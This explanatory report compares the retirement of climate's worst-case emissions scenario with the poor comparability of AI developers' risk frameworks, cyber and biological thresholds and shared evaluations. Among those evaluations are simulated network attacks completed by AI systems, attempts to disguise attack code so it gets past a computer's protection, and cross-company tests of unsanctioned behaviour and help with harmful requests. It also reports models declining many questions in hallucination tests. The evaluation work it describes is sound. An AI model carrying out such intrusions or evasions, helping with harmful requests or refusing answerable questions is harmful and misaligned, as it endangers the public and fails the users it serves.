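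Published figures for the size of the cut vary. In Science Feedback's *What is RCP8.5?*, Pierre Friedlingstein, one of the designers, put emissions in 2100 at 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the High scenario and "about 100" in the old one. His first figure matches the data ScenarioMIP released on 1 September, but his second is too low. In the table, the figures for all sources are Hausfather's, and the others come from Pielke's April post and Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*.

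| Carbon dioxide, billion tonnes | SSP5-8.5 | High, April placeholder | High, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2100, fossil fuels and industry | 128 | 71 | – |
| In 2100, all sources, after removals | about 126 | – | 55 |
| Total to 2100, fossil fuels | 7,380 | 4,349 | 3,438 |
| Total 2024–2100, all sources | about 7,600 | – | 3,820 |

Emissions in 2100 are therefore less than half those in SSP5-8.5, and total emissions over the century are about half. This is the first time in four generations of models that the highest scenario is lower than the one before it. Hausfather ran the highest scenario from each generation through FaIR, a simple climate model.

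| Highest scenario | Used in | Warming in 2100, with the 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| SRES A1FI | CMIP3 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.1) |
| RCP8.5 | CMIP5 | 4.9°C (3.7–6.5) |
| SSP5-8.5 | CMIP6 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| High | CMIP7 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |

RCP8.5 warms the planet more than SSP5-8.5 with less carbon dioxide because it assumes more methane and nitrous oxide.

### Why 4°C is still possible

Warming depends on more than emissions. The climate may be more sensitive than the central estimate, or oceans and plants may absorb less carbon. The versions of FaIR used in the calculations have a middle climate sensitivity of 3°C, and some have sensitivities above 5°C. If warming in 2100 rose in proportion to sensitivity, a sensitivity of about 3.6°C would raise warming in the High scenario from 3.3 to 4°C. The sensitivity needed is somewhat higher because the ocean delays part of the warming. More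 than one in twenty FaIR versions exceed 4°C of warming by 2100 in the High scenario, as do about 3 per cent in the Medium scenario, where current policies continue.

Warming also continues after 2100. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* projects that the High scenario will reach the old worst case's 2100 level around 2150. Hausfather estimates a 60 per cent chance that warming in the High scenario will pass 4°C by then, and about a 20 per cent chance that it will pass 5°C. Many studies that used RCP8.5 to describe a world 4°C warmer therefore still describe a possible world, but most of them put it too early.

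### The dispute of May 2026

ScenarioMIP, which is part of CMIP, decided to withdraw the scenario. As McSweeney and colleagues explain, the IPCC doesn't develop, own or retire scenarios, and it had published nothing that called one wrong when President Trump posted about the decision on 16 May. He wrote on Truth Social that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House amplified the post. A scenario can't be wrong in the way a forecast can, although its assumptions can be implausible.

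The Trump administration had made a more careful criticism earlier, in an executive order of May 2025. It objected that federal agencies had used RCP8.5 even though the scenario's coal use exceeded estimates of recoverable reserves, and said that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. Ritchie, Dowlatabadi, Hausfather and Peters had already made similar points.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and long-standing critic of RCP8.5, had reported the change in April. He welcomed the new set but wrote that the old scenarios describe "impossible futures" and that the research, policy and regulation based on them rest on "a foundation of sand". The designers' claim is weaker, because they use "implausible" to mean very unlikely but not impossible. Pielke also says that they declared another CMIP6 scenario, SSP3-7.0, implausible. Their sentence names only SSP5-8.5,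 but his inference is fair, because they designed the High scenario to have the highest plausible emissions, and carbon dioxide emissions over the century are about a third higher in SSP3-7.0 than in High.

Pielke disagrees with the designers about the cause. In a May post that a reader quoted under Schmidt's article, he argued that the coal assumption alone had always made RCP8.5 implausible, so neither cheap renewables nor climate policy deserves the credit. Andrew King, one of the designers, credits climate action in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (2026).

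Hausfather, Peters and Forster replied that RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome and that the world has still made real progress. They estimated that progress by comparing today's policies, represented by the preliminary Medium scenario, with the average of the published baselines. The average baseline leads to about 3.5°C of warming in 2100 and Medium to 2.8°C, a reduction of 0.7°C. Comparing Medium with RCP8.5 would have given a reduction of 1.7°C.

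The 0.7°C is an estimate, since nobody can observe the world that would have existed without climate policy. It is probably slightly too low, because the baselines come from a database published in 2022, which already includes some of the fall in clean energy prices. Independent projections give the estimate some support. Before the 2015 Paris Agreement, the International Energy Agency projected 3.5°C of warming and the research group Climate Action Tracker projected 3.6°C. Climate Action Tracker's figure for current policies has since fallen to 2.6°C.

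Schmidt called the idea that the update was an admission of error "bad faith BS". CMIP replaces its scenarios in every round, and ScenarioMIP had worked on this replacement in public since 2023. But besides updating the starting year, the designers explicitly judged the old emissions implausible, so people who had relied on SSP5-8.5 as a likely future had good reason to take notice.

### Names and expiry dates

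The old names were easy to misread. Some people took the 8.5 for degrees of warming, and the label doesn't show that the scenario was near the top of its range. Trump's post was about RCP8.5, although the designers had written about SSP5-8.5. The new names are clearer because they describe emissions, but "Medium" still sounds like the expected outcome, and the designers had to warn that it isn't.

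Only people who read the technical paper will see such a warning. Pielke expects some researchers to use High as a baseline despite the designers' statement. In *Fool Us Once* (2026), he quotes a September opinion article in the *New York Times*, by Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells, that called the new results "forecasts". Three weeks earlier, Hausfather had written in his own explainer that although it was tempting to treat Medium as a forecast, there was no reason to expect current policies to stay unchanged.

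Scenario names also need version numbers. The High scenario that people argued about in May was a placeholder with the same name as the final version but about a quarter more fossil carbon dioxide. The modelling teams had shared their data with researchers in February, but the rules barred anyone from publishing analyses of the data before September, so the public dispute relied on the provisional figures.

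Old inputs can also stay in use long after better ones exist. Schmidt's example is ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that the AIMIP models learned from, which still uses a 2008 projection of the Sun's output that did not match what happened. He thinks taking a decade to update the scenarios is far too slow, and that annual updates would be possible if funders made them a priority. Frequent updates would make it harder to compare new results with old ones, but keeping the old scenario for reruns, clearly labeled as no longer plausible, would partly solve this problem.

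A scenario could also come with a condition for reviewing it. For RCP8.5, the obvious condition was actual coal use falling well below the assumed path. If its designers had promised a review at that point, users could have seen the problem during the 2010s, without waiting for the next generation of climate models.

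## Can the risk assessments of AI developers be compared today?

AI developers have no equivalent of the shared emissions path that makes climate projections comparable. Each company starts from its own safety framework, a published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the developer says it will add safeguards. The thresholds determine which dangers a company tests for and which results count as a warning. Two companies can therefore reach different verdicts on equally dangerous systems.

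### Cyber thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic side by side. The paper, published in July, quotes version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Google had replaced that version in April with version 3.1 (2026), which keeps the same cyber wording. The table paraphrases the thresholds.

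| Developer and policy | Level | What the AI system must do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of security flaws | Not stated |
| OpenAI, the same | Critical | Find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not stated |
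| Google, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | None | – | – |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy mentioned sophisticated cyberattacks but left the threshold and the safeguards for later. Version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, but its policy doesn't commit it to any particular response.

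OpenAI's wording may soon change. In August the company said it was rewriting its whole Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI still used the existing thresholds and declared its new system, Astra, the first to meet the Critical threshold.

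OpenAI's thresholds describe what a system can do, while Google's describe how much harm would follow. Suppose a system can attack a reasonably well-defended company network from start to finish without help. That alone meets OpenAI's High threshold. To decide whether it meets Google's, an assessor has to estimate how many criminals would use it, how many more attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do. If ransomware gangs are limited by laundering money, not by breaking in, the extra harm may be small. The system would then be above OpenAI's threshold but below Google's, even if both companies had the same test results.

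Google's threshold can also be the stricter one. A system that is poor at breaking into networks might still give an attacker who is already inside excellent advice on wrecking industrial machinery. That could add a lot of expected harm without automating an attack. In OpenAI's definition, automation is only one way of removing bottlenecks, so it is debatable whether the High threshold would cover this system.

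Two systems released in April 2026 show the practical effect of these differences. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a programme that gives trusted users wider access. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

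*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because of cybersecurity concerns. This response was arguably stricter than OpenAI's, but nobody could have predicted it from Anthropic's written policy. A reader who compared only the formal classifications would have seen a warning for the weaker system and none for the stronger one.

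The gap is wider at the highest levels, because neither Google nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. A Google system as capable as Astra could therefore reach only the same level as a much weaker one. A formal threshold can also be expensive for the company that has it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing needs. Anterola and colleagues worry that if one company adopts weaker or less verifiable thresholds, its competitors will come under pressure to do the same.

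### Biological thresholds

The biological thresholds look more alike. The table again gives paraphrases, based on Google's current version and, for the other two developers, the latest versions that Anterola and colleagues quote.

| Developer and level | Assumed attacker | Compared with | What the AI system must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | "Significantly help" them make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
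| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | Not stated | "Significantly help" with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" help in creating known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the system does the work itself | Not stated | Enable a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention |
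| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | A material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Google added the tracked level in April to catch less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

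At the lower level, all three companies are concerned with attackers who are not top experts, and Anterola and colleagues think a common threshold is more feasible here than elsewhere. But they caution that the agreement is only in the wording. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the attacker's knowledge, while Google describes the attacker's resources, so a wealthy group with no scientific training and a biology graduate with no money would count differently under the two descriptions.

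The attacker that a threshold assumes can also change from one version of a policy to the next. Anthropic's version 2.2 set its upper threshold at substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes. In February 2026 the company said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help such programmes. By April the upper threshold used expert-backed teams as its example instead, and Anthropic judged that the next system, Claude Opus 4.7, did not pass it. Because the two findings concern different attackers, they don't show whether the newer system is less dangerous. Climate modellers avoid this problem by keeping their compulsory experiments the same from one phase to the next. Anterola and colleagues classify state programmes as now outside the biological thresholds of all three companies.

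The choice of baseline can affect the result of a risk assessment as much as the choice of attacker. Suppose a novice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, 4 in 1,000 with the AI systems already on sale, and 5 in 1,000 with a new system. The new system makes success five times as likely as with the 2021 tools, but only a quarter more likely than with the systems already on sale.

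Google uses both comparisons. It defines its thresholds against a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public systems can do and how well their developers protect them. If a rival has already released an equally capable system with few safeguards, Google counts the marginal risk of its own release as probably low. Google could therefore reject a system in March and accept the same system in June because a rival had released one in between. This makes sense for a single decision, since Google's release would add less danger after the rival's. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk against competitors could gradually weaken everyone's standards.

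None of the three definitions specifies how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful". Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading AI systems answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as those with only an internet search. None of the thresholds is precise enough to tell whether that improvement would meet it. Much of the difficulty of making a weapon is laboratory work, which a written test doesn't measure.

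Anthropic ran into this problem with its own wording. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a system passes the lower threshold, and that the upper threshold's "significant help", read literally, described what "many models already" provide. Anthropic rejected the literal reading because it did not match the risks the policy was meant to cover, and said it would probably revise the text. That judgement may well be right, but the two readings of the same sentence led to opposite answers, and an outside assessor couldn't have known which one to use.

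Companies also differ in what they do when they are unsure. In 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, and Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold, also as a precaution. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. The classifications alone don't show whether Google's system was less capable or Google required stronger evidence.

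Google's definition also refers to "reference scenarios", but these are the company's own, and the framework's section on the threshold doesn't describe them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a section on threat modelling for these weapons. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the summary of Google's assessment is that the company "cannot rule out various thresholds". This wording is closer to that of Google's competitors, but it doesn't make the underlying scenarios more similar.

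### Attackers that nobody describes

Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the policies of twelve developers, as they stood in April 2026. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for weapons or cyberattacks. Microsoft distinguished people with doctorates in relevant fields from "medium-skilled" people with a general scientific education. Magic, which builds coding systems, gave the most detailed description, of a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing to break critical infrastructure.

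Most of the others used words such as "expert", "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Much more exact descriptions are possible. For example, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, have sorted the people who might steal AI systems into five groups. One is a single person proficient in information security who has a few weeks, their own equipment and up to $10,000.

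These details affect how a company should test. Suppose an AI system completes a certain attack in 5 per cent of attempts. An attacker who can afford five attempts succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 per cent

An attacker who can make 100 attempts succeeds with a probability of 99 per cent, while one who can make fewer attempts has a lower chance against the same system. An evaluator needs to decide how much time and money the attacker has to know which probability is relevant. Several companies say they want their tests to be realistic, but a test can be realistic only with respect to a particular attacker.

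Zhang proposes that assessors specify six things about the attacker before they test: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The proposal is modelled on medicine, where researchers write down their analysis plan before a trial so that they can't adjust it to the results. This would help comparison only if companies chose similar attackers or published enough detail for others to rerun the test. If two companies specified different attackers, their results still wouldn't be comparable, though readers could at least see why.

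Such effects can be large in company ratings. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), whom Zhang cites, compared six agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record. The correlations between the agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and 38 per cent of the divergence came from differences in which attributes the agencies assessed. The agencies were rating the same companies, but AI developers use different criteria to assess different systems, which makes it even harder to tell where their disagreements come from.

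Developers of open-weight systems are the least likely to describe the attackers they have in mind. Zhang notes that major ones, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published nothing on the subject. Yet the attacker matters most for these systems, because anyone can download one, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back.

### What the surveys of frameworks found

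Zhang compared the attackers, but other surveys have compared whole frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists which parts appear in the twelve published policies. All twelve include safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Nine have capability thresholds, eight have conditions for halting development, and only seven commit the company to drawing out a system's full abilities during testing. The lack of a shared commitment to full testing makes comparison difficult, because a company that tests half-heartedly can report lower risk than one that tests thoroughly.

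METR's counts show that the frameworks share an outline, but METR counts a vague threshold the same as an exact one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published its own analysis of common elements in 2024, and Stelling and colleagues note that it didn't score the frameworks either.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

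Risk identification, which includes risk modelling, matters most for comparison, and its median score was 16 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, partly because thresholds use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a risk model and an accepted level of risk, an outsider can't check why a company set a threshold at a given level, let alone convert it into another company's threshold.

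These scores record whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. They are also based on published documents, and a company may do careful risk modelling that it doesn't publish. But outsiders can compare only what they can see, so unpublished work is of little use for comparison.

The survey also shows that better disclosure is possible. A framework that combined the best practice any company already follows on each criterion would score 54 per cent. Meta, for example, publishes numbered threat scenarios. In one, small groups of people with low or moderate skill gain enough scientific ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work. Meta doesn't specify the number of people, the time or the success rate, but another developer could use the scenario as a starting point.

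### What the law requires

The legal rules on risk assessment leave most choices to the companies. Developers of the most capable general-purpose systems can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice. As METR quotes it, the code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each risk in terms of what a system can do, including at least one tier that the system hasn't reached. Signatories may also use estimates of risk. They must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can then compare them even where the public can't.

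This measure doesn't require two companies to use the same tiers or the same attacker. One company could define a tier by how well its system answers the company's private biology questions, and another by an expert's opinion of its system's laboratory advice. Both could argue that their tiers are measurable. The code also requires "state of the art" risk modelling, but it doesn't define the term, so companies could still use different tiers and attackers.

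California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. It is therefore easier to show that a company has broken exact thresholds than vague ones. The law doesn't set a common standard that all developers must meet.

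According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. A common reference scenario could adopt this shared definition of harm, but the definition does not specify who the attacker is, what they are compared with or how many attempts they make.

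SB 53's definition of harm doesn't match every company's threshold, because it requires the damage to come from a single incident. If an AI system helped criminals commit 100,000 extra frauds a year at $20,000 each, the extra damage would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the legal threshold. Google's threshold is based on expected harm, so an assessor might count those frauds together.

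### Reasons to leave the differences alone

Companies have legitimate reasons to assess risk differently, because they offer different products to different users. Google points out that a small private release may be much less dangerous than a large public one, and a developer that publishes its system for download faces risks that a company with an online service can control. A single verdict for all of them would be misleading, so each assessment should state the form of access. If two companies assess the same attack, one for a public release and the other for a release to screened customers, readers can then see how much of the difference comes from access.

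A common standard could also make mistakes harder to correct. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. The long use of SSP5-8.5 supports this concern. If the whole industry had adopted Anthropic's wording for its lower biological threshold, every company would now be using wording that Anthropic itself considers a poor measure of the risk. Regular review would reduce this danger, as it would for climate scenarios.

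The best argument for keeping several approaches is that they may find more dangers. Google has a threshold for systems that manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not. xAI and NAVER list loss of control as a risk category. If all developers assessed one agreed list of scenarios, they could all miss a danger left off it, just as climate models that share code can share an error.

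So far, however, companies don't use most of this variety to look for new dangers. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and that frameworks concentrate on predefined categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. The companies mostly examine the same few dangers, but they assume different attackers, use different baselines and leave different words undefined. Different lists of dangers are worth keeping, but three unexplained meanings of "significant" seem to have no benefit.

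The companies partly accept the case for common rules. Google says that its safeguards will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. On 30 November OpenAI called on leading developers to agree on common capability thresholds and to show that they have adequate safeguards before they cross each one, according to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна. It suggested measuring progress with perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text, in combination with other tests. A common measure of this kind would show which systems are more capable in general, but not how much a system would help a novice build a weapon, which depends on the novice, the access and the safeguards.

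## Which common tests and common scenarios for AI already exist?

A common test gives different AI systems the same task. A common scenario gives different assessors the same assumptions about the world.

Climate researchers can use a single run both to compare models and to estimate warming. Testing an AI system produces only a score, which somebody still has to turn into an estimate of harm.

### A simulated attack on a company network

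The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a practice network in which an AI system tries to break into a simulated company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, describes the attack as 32 steps in 9 milestones. The system has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and finally copy data from a protected database. It has standard hacking tools and can process up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

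Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first system to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The table adds later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and from a joint British and American test of Kimi K3.

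| System | Developer | Attempts that finished | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0 of 10 | 16 steps |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | Anthropic | 3 of 10 | 22 steps |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Anthropic | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5, first report | OpenAI | 2 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 report | OpenAI | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | – | As far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
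| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | – | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 1 of 10 | About halfway |

Ten attempts leave a lot to chance. A system that finishes 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. If two systems each had a true rate of 45 per cent, one would still beat the other by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, an evaluator needs roughly this many attempts with each system:

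n ≈ 7.8 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 30 and 60 per cent, that is about 40 attempts each. AISI estimates that a full run costs roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so 40 runs would cost about $3,400. That seems cheap for a much firmer result, although newer systems may cost more. Average progress is a steadier measure than the number of completions, because it also counts the progress made in attempts that fall short.

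The table has two rows for Mythos Preview because AISI tested two versions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that people disagreed about how good the system was partly because some had seen results for an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, and others for a much stronger one. Mixing rounds of testing can also mislead. Comparing GPT-5.5's first result with the newer Mythos Preview's makes Anthropic's system look three times as successful, but in AISI's May results it is only twice as successful. AISI gives no reason for GPT-5.5's rise from 2 to 3, which could easily be chance. Test results therefore need version numbers and dates, as emissions scenarios do.

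The computing budget also affects the results. Performance on the range was still improving when systems reached the limit of 100 million tokens. For a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare systems over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what the newest systems can do. Climate modellers also keep their quadrupling experiment so that they can compare models over time.

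Unlike climate experiments, AI tests have a top score. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest short-suite tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task the systems can handle. Another evaluator, Irregular, found the same problem in its own tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's newest system succeeded every time in simulated network attacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already reached 94 per cent. A test that every leading system passes can't rank them, so evaluators have to keep replacing their tests, which makes new systems harder to compare with older ones.

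The range is also easier to attack than a real company's network. The evaluators give the system network access at the start, nobody defends the range, and the system isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside. OpenAI's High threshold concerns reasonably well-defended targets, so finishing the range doesn't show whether a system meets it.

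Other tests include some defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of cyber ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tests whether systems can disguise their attack code to get past a computer's protection. The systems sometimes succeed, but they leave warning signs, and their results vary a lot from run to run.

Failures are hard to interpret too. An earlier version of Mythos Preview couldn't finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part that involves ordinary office computers, so little could be learned about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

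### When several institutes test the same system

Government AI institutes formed an international network in November 2024 and have run joint testing exercises since then. In the first exercise, testers from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, faithfulness to a given text and ability in several languages. In 2025 a larger group put the same kinds of harmful request to two open-weight systems in ten languages, and compared automatic grading with human grading. Another exercise that year tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

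The institutes ran these exercises mainly to improve their methods. The same system can score differently if the translation, computing budget or grader changes, and several teams have to test it to find out by how much. The exercises are therefore useful preparation for comparing systems, but their scores are a poor basis for ranking developers.

Two institutes separately assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight system that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and their results partly differed. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged the system's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI reached the same conclusion on its short tasks, but on its ranges GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older than GLM-5.2.

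The institutes' results agreed where AISI used short tasks, but AISI's two kinds of test gave different estimates. Depending on the test, a defender would expect dangerous abilities to reach freely downloadable systems in four months or seven. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a system that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

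The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a system from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it significantly below the newest leading systems. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results of the other test, in which systems had to turn software flaws into working attacks. The leading American systems averaged 76.2 per cent, Kimi K3 32.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 24.4 per cent. The American systems gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

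The institutes switched off the American companies' system-level safeguards for this test to measure the systems' full capabilities. The public versions have those safeguards on. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3 for download, so users can usually remove its protections. The test therefore shows that the American systems are better at hacking, but it doesn't show which system would help an ordinary criminal more.

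### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's systems

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's public models, and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. For the tests, both companies relaxed some of their products' usual safeguards.

In OpenAI's tests for made-up answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of them but also got more wrong. The two companies could agree on these results and still disagree about which models did better, because that depends on how they score unanswered questions. For example, a system that answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 25 right is correct 83 per cent of the time when it answers. A system that answers 90 and gets 60 right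 is correct only 67 per cent of the time when it answers, but it gives more than twice as many correct answers.

Anthropic focused on how the models behaved in difficult simulated situations, including tests of unsanctioned behaviour. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than o3 or its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests. Anthropic designed and graded these tests, so another company might have drawn the line between harmful and legitimate requests differently.

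Each company also knew its own models better, so it could more easily tell a real weakness in them from an awkward set-up. Neither company intended an exact ranking. The exercise showed that competitors can give each other enough access to find problems, but it did not measure how much harm those problems would cause. That would require estimates of how many people make such requests and how many could act on the answers.

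### Scenarios of how AI may develop

Governments and research groups have also written common scenarios for AI, most of them about how quickly the technology will improve. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published one set in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios and scores each on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. It also extrapolates from METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate.

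| Scenario | How the length of tasks changes | Software task in mid-2030 | Problem-solving score (2 in late 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | 2 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last | 2 days | 3 |
| Progress Continues | Keeps doubling at the current rate | 24 days | 4 |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10 per cent faster than the last | More than a month | 5 |

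We can reproduce these figures. If systems can handle a task of length H₀ today, then after n doublings they can handle

H = H₀ × 2ⁿ

The Stalls figure implies a starting point of about 2 hours in 2025. With one doubling every seven months, H doubles about 8.3 times in the roughly 58 months to mid-2030 and reaches about 620 hours, or 26 days. In the Slows scenario, the doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months and then longer, so H doubles only about 4.7 times in the same period and reaches about 52 hours. Both results are close to the published ones if a "day" means 24 hours. Reading it as an eight-hour working day would understate the length of the tasks threefold.

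The same rule gives absurd results for Accelerates. Doubling times of 7, 6.3, 5.7 months and so on never add up to more than 70 months, so the formula gives infinitely long tasks by mid-2031. For mid-2030 it already gives tasks of more than 20 years. Hobbs and colleagues report only "more than a month", which is sensible because nobody has data on tasks anywhere near that long.

The paper uses evidence up to October 2025, and some of it was soon out of date. By February 2026, when the paper was published, METR's estimate for software tasks had reached 12 hours, three times as long as the Stalls scenario allows for 2030. Progress could still stall from this higher level, but the published number is now too low for that case.

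The paper also has eight variants in which some abilities advance faster or slower than others. One is Forgetful AI, in which systems reason well but can't retain what they learn after release. The OECD team interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 matched the Slows and Continues scenarios, although all nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The team assigned no probabilities.

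*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the UK Government Office for Science wrote with AISI and the government's technology department, has five scenarios. They vary in what AI can do, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it replaces and how far countries cooperate.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | What happens around it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Limited use, few job losses, and security measures that contain most harms |
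| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Open-weight systems nearly match the best ones, and malicious use is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most mental tasks | International standards, many new jobs and an economic boom |
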